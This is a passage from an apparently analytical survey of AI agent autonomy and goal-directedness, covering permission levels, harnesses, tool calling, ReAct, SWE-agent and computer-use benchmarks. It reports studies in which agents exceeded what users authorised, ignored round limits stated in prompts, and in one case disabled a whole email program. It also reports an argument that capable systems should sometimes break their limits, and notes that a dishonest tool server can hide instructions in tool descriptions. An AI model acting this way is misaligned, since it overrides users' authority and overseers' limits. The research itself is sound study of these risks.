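The experiments used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings of a 10 cm block would reduce the typical error from 1 cm to about half a centimetre. In another task, the model knew the heights and had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of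 its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues also tested each skill separately, for example by asking the model only for the height of one block. They used the results to simulate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully. In March and April 2025, they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask.

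Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, particularly when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough that they might have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

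Long inputs can also make models perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues tested whether length explained the Gemini models' results. They led each model through the same subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, although the text was at least as long. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement alone did not bring it near the level its skills allowed.

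The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this to suggest that goal-directedness is a property of the model that is fairly independent of the task. This conflicts somewhat with the functional view, which attributes agency to the whole system. But every model used the same simple harness, so the experiment could not show how much a different harness would change the scores. A harness that required five readings of each block would probably have removed much of the shortfall without any change to the model.

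The results are also old for this field, since the models date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering because these often invented the environment's replies. They say that establishing the measure would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model may have taken few readings because its developers trained it to keep answers short.

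Behaviour alone may not reveal such competing goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a system with the wrong objective may still act helpfully because helpful behaviour is useful to it. This is a reason to study models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

### Very simple systems that pass

The causal test excludes an ordinary thermostat, but a slightly better one would pass. It could switch the heater on, check whether the room gets warmer, and reverse its rule if the room gets colder. This takes only a few lines of code, and the thermostat would then adapt when the effect of its action changes.

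Supporters of the functional view can accept the result. Kenton and colleagues set out to detect goal-directed influence, and they note that other accounts of agency require much more, such as self-awareness and planning. The improved thermostat adapts to one change in one device, whereas a mailbox assistant might adapt to changes in dozens of tools, including changes its builders did not foresee. The range of changes a system can handle seems more informative than whether it passes the test once.

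Ryan Carey raised a harder problem in the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which introduced the paper. He objected that the test requires us to know what counts as a system's policy, and doubted that there is an objectively right answer. Whether the mailbox assistant passes depends on that answer. If its policy is the complete rule that leads from every possible input to an action, fixed weights and fixed code give it a fixed policy. The news about the button is just another input, and the assistant fails. If its policy is the way it treats answered messages, the policy changes when the news arrives, and the assistant passes.

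Tom Everitt, who worked on both the causal test and the block experiments, replied that repetition provides a natural division. Each message is a new round, but the button works the same way over many rounds, and a system can adjust between them. On this reading, an assistant that keeps notes is a better candidate for agency than one that starts each session without them, because it can use what it learned in earlier sessions. Everitt also suggested a category of "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves rather than merely inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training. People belong in this category because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again. An ordinary thermostat lacks this ability, but an assistant that changes course during a session has at least some of it.

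### Text about the world

The model in a mailbox assistant receives only text about the mailbox. If a faulty tool reports "archived" while it deletes messages, the assistant will carry on, and if the tool wrongly reports a deletion, the assistant will stop unnecessarily. A critic can therefore argue that the assistant adapts to words, as the simulated bus driver did, and that a short story about a conscientious clerk would have led to the same output.

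But people also rely on reports, and a pilot flying by instruments can crash because of a faulty altimeter. The functional view depends on the causal loop between the system and the mailbox, a kind of loop the survey persona lacks. When the mailbox changes, the harness puts different text into the model's input, and the model's output then changes the mailbox.

Researchers could test this difference by changing what the button does, leaving its description alone, and letting the assistant search the archive. In a second trial, they could change only the description. If the assistant responds to the new description but ignores an empty archive, it is relying on the description rather than the actual state of the mailbox.

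MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has the same problem. If goals can be chosen flexibly enough, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because one can say that it wants to do exactly what it does. They conclude that measuring a language model against the text it outputs "would not be very insightful". For the mailbox assistant, one should instead measure the effect on the messages. The calculation should also include the user's instructions, because a system that pursues a different goal for each user may otherwise appear to have none.

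### Where the system ends

Suppose the model goes on calling the archive tool after the change, but the harness checks the archive, finds it empty and blocks the next call. The model alone fails the test, but a system that includes the harness passes. If neither the model nor the harness detects the problem, but a clerk reads the log each evening and rewrites the instructions, only a system that includes the clerk passes.

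Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the real goal, the algorithm will label a step towards it as the goal. The number of agents can also change. In their example, a learning program with one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how good they are counts as two agents in a detailed diagram but one in a coarser diagram. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton expected that a simplified diagram would usually still contain at least one agent, but had no results to show this.

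The algorithm also wrongly attributes all decisions to a single agent when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal. It could treat the clerk and the mailbox assistant as one agent if both worked only to keep the office's records. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to fix. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) now say that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

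Carey concluded that the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a way of identifying them. Everitt agreed that its main value was in clarifying concepts. Still, the answer is not arbitrary, because the experiment has a definite result once someone specifies the boundary. Drawing the boundary in several places can even be useful. For example, if the office's messages survive only when the clerk reads the log, then the clerk is the one who adapts, and the office still needs the clerk.

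## The view that autonomy is what designers and users allow

On a third view, autonomy is mainly a matter of the settings that designers and users choose. For example, the clerk who reads the mailbox assistant's log could change a setting so that the assistant asks before it archives anything. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) state this view most fully in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user, and they treat it as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's capability and surroundings.

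They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. A system with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role. The table applies them to an imaginary coding assistant that has to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The model and the tools are the same in every row.

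| Level | User's role | What the assistant may do | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Read the code and suggest changes, but make none without approval | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit files and run tests for its share of the work | Edits the same plan and code, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plan and write the whole fix, stopping to ask how the shop wants to handle refunds | Answers questions and requests changes, but does not edit the code |
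| 4 | Approver | Finish the fix and choose a refund method | Supplies a missing password and approves the release |
| 5 | Observer | Release the fix and pay the refunds | Reads the log and can shut everything down |

Commercial coding assistants have settings that control what they can do without approval. OpenAI's Codex has three main ones. In read-only mode, it can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. The usual mode for local work lets it edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there, and a mode called "danger-full-access" removes the restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code, a similar product, needs the user's approval for most edits and commands in Manual mode, while in auto mode a second model reviews actions instead.

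These settings fit the five roles only roughly. The collaborator and consultant levels differ largely in what the user may do, so a list of the assistant's permissions isn't enough to distinguish them. Auto mode is also awkward to classify, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the request, which excludes the reviewing model. Switching from Manual to auto mode therefore raises autonomy under their definition, even if the reviewing model blocks exactly the actions the user would have blocked.

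Feng and colleagues don't regard a higher level as better. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work, and they warn that approvers may lose interest and agree to everything. They also propose that an outside body certify the maximum level at which an agent may operate, and issue a new certificate whenever its tools or surroundings change. One reason they give is that some safety tests check only whether an agent can finish a dangerous task alone. An agent that needs one click of approval would fail such a test and so look safe, though in practice it might be about as risky as one that needs no click.

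### Reading autonomy from code

If autonomy lies in the settings, it should be possible to assess it from the code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agent systems. They scored the orchestration code (roughly, the harness) for impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions available to the system and the environment it can reach. Oversight covers how freely the steps can vary, when the program consults a person, and what that person can see of the system's work. They scored each of these five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

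Many of the scores depend on one line of code. AutoGen's setting for human input, for example, can make the program consult a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Three researchers scored the applications without running them. Eight of the ten got the highest score for actions, and seven never consulted the user.

The researchers' scores agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For actions, though, kappa was only 0.30, partly because developers can add custom tools, which are harder to find in the code. This is a serious weakness because the available actions largely determine how much damage a system can do. Code can also give a misleading picture of oversight, since one part of a program may communicate with the user while several others run without human input. Feng and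 colleagues accept code inspection as an inexpensive first check, but object that it misses how users and agents actually interact.

The two approaches can disagree, as they do on the application GPT-Academic. It got the highest autonomy score for actions, environment and orchestration, because it can run arbitrary code outside a protected environment and has no set limit on its rounds. But it always consults the user, so Feng and colleagues' definition would put it near the bottom. Both results are useful, because the user's role shows how many chances a person has to stop a mistake, and the impact scores show how bad a missed mistake could be. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it.

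### Four dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so slight influence over physical objects counts as much as moderate influence that works through people. Goal complexity runs from one direct goal to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order, and, at the top, goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They rated four systems, all of them old by now:

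| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can only affect a simulated board, while Claude can operate a computer. A scale based on the user's role alone would not show this difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings are judgements rather than measurements. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) instead uses five dimensions, including learning and consistency over time.

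### Knowing when to hand over

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into a scale from 0 to 5:

- **Level 0:** a factory arm repeats fixed movements, even if a part is missing.
- **Level 1:** a grammar checker suggests corrections.
- **Level 2:** a robot vacuum cleans a room alone but needs help with new obstacles.
- **Level 3:** a surgical robot stitches a wound alone and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.
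- **Level 4:** a warehouse robot works continuously within a fence, and supervisors can override it.
- **Level 5:** a farm management system makes every decision, from planting to harvest, without oversight.

To get from level 2 to level 3, a system has to recognise for itself when to return control to a person. A developer can permit it to call the surgeon, but that permission does not give it this ability.

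*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which Mirsky co-wrote, shows that this scale and Feng and colleagues' can rate the same agents very differently. Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted access to the command line of their own virtual machines. The agents had no restrictions on tool use and could even rewrite their own instructions. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with them and trying to make them fail. With those permissions, the agents could have worked at or near Feng and colleagues' approver level, but Shapira and colleagues put them at Mirsky's level 2 because they did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. For example, one agent that was asked to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program and never properly checked whether the secret was gone.

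The agents also made little use of their freedom. The software prompted them every 30 minutes to check for anything that needed attention, but they rarely used these prompts to work through a long plan. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The scheduling functions were faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but the researchers did not see the agents plan on their own after the repair either. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may behave differently. Although the agents asked for help often, they did not always ask at the right time. They requested instructions they may not have needed, and one did not stop when it lacked the tool for the job.

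### Where capability comes back in

Feng and colleagues run into a similar problem when they propose a way to measure their levels of autonomy. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

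The evaluation estimates how much help an agent needs, but the definition concerns what the agent is permitted to do. Suppose the shop's coding assistant has to ask before every edit but could fix the bug without help. It is at level 1 by design, yet it would come out at level 5 if the evaluators let it work alone, as the first round requires. Replacing its model with a better one could also raise its measured level without changing its permissions. The estimate is useful to someone choosing permissions, but it does not show which permissions the agent has.

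Zheng, Dong and four colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, avoid the confusion by using one scale for what a system can do and another for what an organisation allows. All six work for ExxonMobil companies, and they describe two systems in use there. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of working towards a goal without step-by-step supervision, but a person approves the important repairs because a bad one could corrupt other data. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is capable of carrying out tasks under supervision, but it only gives advice because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to reverse.

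In this scheme, a system's capability sets the highest permission level that an organisation may grant it. That would rule out Feng and colleagues' unattended calculator, because the simplest systems may run only when a person calls them. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a narrow scope, which seems more sensible but is hard to reconcile with their limit.

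### An inspection step that the system cannot skip

A physics-modelling system from May 2026 shows how a developer might choose permissions based on a known failure rate. *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues) describes a system in which language models write programs that predict how materials such as rubber, skin and brain tissue deform under load. One model, the Creator, writes the program. Another, the Inspector, checks it against nine physical constraints, for example that stretching and releasing the material creates no energy. If the Inspector finds a violation, the program goes back to the Creator.

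The Creator can choose the program's structure and training method, but it cannot skip the inspection. Tacke and colleagues made the inspection mandatory because, even with Claude Opus 4.7, about one in ten proposals was physically invalid when the Creator worked alone. Adding the Inspector raised the share of valid programs from 90% to 95% with Opus and from 47% to 60% with Kimi K2.5. If the Creator could reliably judge its own work, they would let it decide when to call the Inspector.

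A programmer can set permission and capability separately, but a sensible choice of permission depends on capability. The experiment compared inspection with no inspection, but the Creator never got to choose between them, so the results do not show how many bad programs would get through if inspection were optional.

In another version, Tacke and colleagues let the Inspector run numerical tests of the constraints, with instructions to do so only when unsure. Although both models had the same permission, Opus usually ran one or two tests, while Kimi ran either all of them or none. Kimi's share of valid programs rose from 60% to 83%, while Opus's fell from 95% to 93%. With about 120 programs in each condition, Opus's fall amounts to two or three programs and may be due to chance. Tacke and colleagues attribute it to cases in which Opus was wrongly confident and did not run the test that would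 have exposed the error.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

Permissions limit a system's autonomy only if the system stays within them, and this depends heavily on how people set the limit. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which an author agent and a reviewer agent worked in a loop. When only the prompt stated the maximum number of rounds, the loops exceeded it, and one ran for 67 rounds instead of 30. A counter in the harness would have stopped that loop at 30.

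Much of what users want to forbid never appears in a setting or a prompt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether coding agents do more than the user authorised on harmless tasks. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what was allowed, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the prompt did not. This suggests that the agent respected clear limits but relied on the prompt to state them rather than working them out from the task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) used incomplete instructions for managing software services. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than intended. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use because the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

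Mirsky argues that a capable system should sometimes break its limits on purpose, as when a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to move explosives away from a fire. On Feng and colleagues' view, the robot would be exceeding the autonomy its designers gave it, however good the result. The coding studies give little reason to trust current systems with such exceptions, because in many of the cases where agents overstepped, they were guessing what the user wanted.

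Limits in code are firmer, but they also have gaps. In Anthropic's software for building agents, a rule that forbids a tool still applies when the user bypasses permission checks. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks before taking a destructive action in a connected app, as long as the app labels the action as destructive.

Design makes a measurable difference. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, across about 7,500 runs of the overeager-agent test, agents overstepped substantially more often in products that let them carry on without asking than in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that the kinds of overstepping depended more on the tools' interfaces than on the underlying model. Better permission rules together with purpose-built tools reduced overstepping by up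 to 52%, so nearly half remained even in the best case.

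## What tools and a limited set of actions add

An agent can act only through the tools its harness gives it, so the choice of tools also limits how it can overstep. It is less clear how far tools change the model's behaviour within that limit. A search result or a file listing can contain facts that nobody put in the prompt, and the model's next steps may depend on them. That is a reason to doubt the sceptical view that tool results, being text, only give the model more to talk about.

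### How a tool call works

Suppose a shop's customer service agent can issue refunds. Its harness might describe the refund tool like this, in JSON, a common text format for data:

```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "description": "Refund all or part of an order",
 "parameters": {"order_id": "text", "amount": "number"}}
```

A matching call would look like this:

```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 25}}
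```

Before running anything, the harness checks that the call is valid JSON, that the tool exists and that the amount is a number. A well-designed harness also checks the shop's records, for example whether the customer paid at least 25 for that order. If a check fails, the harness returns an error message, and the model can correct the call in the next round. Otherwise the harness runs the refund program and adds the result to the history.

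OpenAI added this arrangement to its API in June 2023 under the name function calling, with models it had trained to produce such calls. Earlier systems had to search ordinary prose for something that looked like a command. Some providers now also enforce the format during generation by setting the probability of any token that would break it to zero. This guarantees that the call is well formed, but it can still be the wrong call, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

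Mistakes of that kind can be hard to trace. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic, whose research agent kept missing information that was easy to find. The developers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a poor choice of sources or a broken tool until they started recording each step.

Function calling standardises what passes between the model and the harness. Developers still had to write separate code to connect each application to each tool, so Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to standardise that connection too. A tool's provider writes one program, called a server, which any application that follows the protocol can use. With 5 applications and 20 tools, developers need 25 pieces of connecting code instead of 100. The application gets a list of tools from each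 server, and the harness copies their names, descriptions and argument formats into the model's input. When the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call to the right server.

Descriptions of a hundred tools, at 200 tokens each, take up 20,000 tokens of the context window. A dishonest server operator can also hide instructions to the model in a tool's description.

### Reasoning between actions

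Many agents still follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, proposed before function calling existed. At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ, which consists of its earlier actions and observations, and it chooses its next action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set:

**Â = A ∪ L**

Here *L* is the set of all possible pieces of language, and an element of *L* is called a thought. A thought does not affect the environment or produce an observation. It is only added to the context, so *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought). After an ordinary action, the context gains both the action and the observation the environment returns, so *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, action, observation).

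This difference matters to the sceptic's argument because an observation can give the model new facts. The model computes a thought from the context and its own weights, so a thought can make known facts easier to use but can't add new ones.

For questions of fact, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, or similar titles if there was no such article. *Lookup* returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and *finish* submitted an answer. An invented run on the question "Which opened first, the Forth Bridge or the Eiffel Tower?" might go like this:

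| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need both dates, starting with the bridge. | search[Forth Bridge] | Five sentences about a railway bridge near Edinburgh, with no opening date |
| 2 | I should look for the opening. | lookup[opened] | A sentence that gives 4 March 1890 |
| 3 | Now I need the tower. | search[Eiffel Tower] | Five sentences, one of which says it was built from 1887 to 1889 |
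| 4 | 1889 is earlier than 1890. | finish[Eiffel Tower] | |

The prompt contained a few runs of this kind, written by people, and the model continued the pattern. To test what each part contributed, Yao and colleagues removed either the actions or the thoughts from the examples. They used PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, so the results are now history (all figures are percentages):

| Task | Reasoning alone | Acting alone | ReAct |
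|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several articles | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER: checking claims | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld: household tasks in a text game | – | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop: finding a product to order | – | 30.1 | 40.0 |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57% across all six, and even its worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best prompt without thoughts. ReAct also did better than earlier systems trained specifically for ALFWorld and WebShop, some on many thousands of examples.

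On HotpotQA, access to Wikipedia did not help overall. Reasoning alone did slightly better than ReAct, and acting alone did worse than a prompt with neither thoughts nor actions, which scored 28.7%. But access changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs and found that invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of those with ReAct. ReAct's failures came mostly from faulty reasoning, including repeating the same steps, and from searches that returned nothing useful. Combining the two methods worked best. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the system took a majority vote among 21 separate attempts at reasoning, which raised the score to 35.1%.

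An ALFWorld run shows why thoughts help with actions. Without them, the model repeatedly tried to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain it. In a story, a character could simply have picked the shaker up. The simulator view can accurately describe observations as lines in a script. But even on that view, tools do more than lengthen the conversation, because the environment writes those lines and the model can't change them to suit the character.

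A later study is better evidence for the simulator view. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the gains on tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test task, rather than from alternating thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. We would expect this if the model were continuing a familiar script.

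The criticism applies mainly to prompting with examples, and developers now train models on tool use directly. In an early experiment by Yao and colleagues with smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four methods when it relied on examples in the prompt, but the best after training on 3,000 successful runs.

### Learning when to call a tool

Those 3,000 runs began with examples that people had written. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model work out for itself where in a text a tool would be useful. Its tools included a calculator, a calendar, a translation system and Wikipedia search. The method had four steps:

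1. The model read ordinary text and proposed places where a tool call might go.
2. The researchers' software ran each call.
3. The software kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict.
4. The researchers trained the model further on the text with the remaining calls written in.

The third step used the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next:

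**keep the call if min(loss without call, loss with call but no result) − loss with call and result ≥ threshold**

Suppose the text reads "the shop sold 36 of its 48 lamps, or 75%". The model might give "75" a probability of 5% without help, 6% after seeing the unanswered call "36 / 48", and 90% after also seeing the result. Using the natural logarithm, the result reduces the loss from 2.8 to 0.1, a drop that would exceed a threshold of 1. A calendar lookup would not help here, so the software would discard it. The formula includes the unanswered call because writing "36 / 48" might itself be a useful hint, and the researchers wanted to credit only what the tool added.

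The finished model solved about 40% of one set of arithmetic word problems, and about 15% when the researchers blocked its tool calls. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so this is good evidence that the tool itself made the difference.

Toolformer shows little agency, however. It learned to call tools because the results made text more predictable, which fits the simulator view well. It couldn't use one tool's result as the input to another, or refine a search after seeing what came back. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can train a model to run a test even when the output doesn't help it predict text.

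### From fixed menus to a whole computer

Designers also have to decide how many actions to allow. The options run roughly from narrow to wide:

| Action space | What the model can output | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | A choice such as "take cup 2" or "buy now" | Impossible or repeated choices |
| Purpose-built commands | Commands such as "replace lines 10 to 12" | Wrong arguments, the wrong command |
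| Code | Any program that the computer will run | Bugs, unintended effects |
| Whole computer | Mouse clicks and keystrokes, based on screenshots | Missed buttons, misread screens |

ALFWorld and WebShop give the model a fixed set of actions. In WebShop, it can search, open a product, choose options and make a simulated purchase. Yao and colleagues limited the actions partly for safety, since a model without a real payment tool can't spend real money. This is the best evidence for the view that autonomy depends on what designers allow, because no increase in skill would let the model make a real purchase. However, the available actions don't determine how well the model uses them. In ALFWorld, adding thoughts raised success from 45% to 71% with the same actions.

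A larger set of actions lets a system do more but gives it more ways to go wrong. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tried to balance the two in software repair. They argued that models need interfaces of their own, much as programmers prefer a good editor to a bare command line. Their system let the model open a file in a 100-line window and replace a range of lines with a single command. A search that found more than 50 matches returned a message requesting a narrower query. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the system rejected it and showed the model the error. The ordinary Linux commands remained available, so the new commands made common steps easier without much reducing what the model could do.

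Yang and colleagues tested these choices with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug reports from real software projects:

| Setup | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Relevant files in the prompt, one answer, no tools | 2.7% |
| Plain Linux shell | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without the edit command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| SWE-agent without the search commands | 15.7% |
| SWE-agent with search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
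| SWE-agent with the whole file shown | 12.7% |

Even with only a plain shell, the model fixed four times as many bugs as it did when giving a single answer without tools. A shell lets the model reproduce a bug, change the code and check whether the change worked. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since a successful run with the shell cost about eleven times as much as one without tools.

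The special commands added another seven percentage points. Yang and colleagues report an advantage of 10.7 points, but they appear to have compared SWE-agent with a shell system that had no worked example in its prompt. SWE-agent had one, so seven points is the fairer figure.

Not every added tool helped. When search results came one at a time, the model tended to go through all of them until it ran out of budget or context, and it did worse than with no search commands. The syntax check helped because one failed edit tends to lead to more. A new attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Difficult edits must account for part of that drop, since they are more likely to fail in the first place.

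Letting a model write code greatly expands what it can do and lets it combine many steps into one action. To check 40 orders, an agent with only an order-lookup tool needs 40 calls, while a short program can loop through them in one action. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang et al., 2024) found that models that acted by writing Python had success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than models that produced JSON or text commands. Fewer actions also mean fewer chances to fail. If each action works 98% of the time and errors can't be corrected, thirty actions all succeed 55% of the time, and ten all succeed 82% of the time. But code can also do damage that a lookup tool can't, such as deleting every order with a single line.

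An agent that controls a whole computer has the widest range of actions, because it can use any program that a person can. It also needs skills that the other designs don't require, such as finding a small button in a screenshot. Designers increasingly combine these approaches. For example, *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on software projects in which they write code and operate the resulting program on screen.

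### Whether stronger models still need special interfaces

A better set of commands made a large difference to a weak model in 2024, but some of that advantage had gone by 2025. That year, SWE-agent's developers released mini-SWE-agent, which dropped the special commands and gave the model only a shell. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed about 65% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked. Its developers say it works nearly as well as SWE-agent.

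Results on OSWorld-MCP, a benchmark that gives agents MCP tools as well as the screen, suggest the same. The tools raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4%, but raised Claude 4 Sonnet's only from 40.1% to 43.3%. The comparison is rough because o3 was limited to 15 steps and Claude to 50. Both models date from 2025.

More recent results show that the harness as a whole still matters a great deal. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, reprint official scores for two models on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix graphical programs, command-line tools and code:

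| Model | In Anthropic's Claude Code | In OpenAI's Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 35.1% |

Each model did far better in its own developer's harness. One likely reason is that developers train models with their own tools. If so, even stronger models' performance still depends partly on having the interface they were trained with.

Other harness changes have also had large effects. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using OpenAI's own harness. The same model scored 62.7% in the standard harness used for every provider, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the company's harness changes two settings to match real use better and does not target the benchmark.

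Ma and colleagues instead limited what each part of their system could do. A manager chooses the next subtask but can't operate the computer. An executor can use either the screen or the command line, and an auditor can inspect the result but not change it. With Qwen 3.7-Plus as the model and Claude Code underneath, the new design raised the WeaveBench score from 51.8% to 80.7%. It also changed how the system kept records and checked its work, so it is unclear how much the narrower roles contributed. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, the same model completed about 9 of the 108 tasks, up from about 3, but in that comparison the new harness also had command-line access that the original lacked.

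These results fit the functional view well. The same weights can solve 41% or 13% of the tasks depending on the code around them, so a statement about what "the model" can do is incomplete unless it specifies the harness. But a better harness could also help a system that follows a fixed routine, so the results don't show that the whole system adapts as the causal test requires.

On present evidence, strong models need less help with editing files and typing commands, but they still benefit from an interface that they were trained on and that lets them do more at each step. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) regards special interfaces for agents as transitional because, it argues, developers should redesign the software itself so that machines can call it directly.

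### Results on whole computers

When *OSWorld* appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the benchmark's tasks and people completed 72.36%. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5, using only the screen, at 86.0% on a revised version. The tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes.

Longer tasks are much harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to claim travel expenses. The agent has to read a guide to the company's rules, find the right amounts in receipts and bank records, take account of an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

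Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of the marks that an agent earns, and the binary score is the share of tasks in which it passes every checkpoint, as Epoch AI explains. The two are easy to confuse, and they differ greatly:

| System | Partial score | Binary score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Original release |
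| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 72.6% | – | Tasks that need no internet access |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, leaderboard in December 2026 | 77.7% | 44.3% | Highest effort setting |

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same subset. In a simulation of response times, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. The figure for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic. Steel.dev, which lists it, warns that changes to the tasks and grading rule out a direct comparison.

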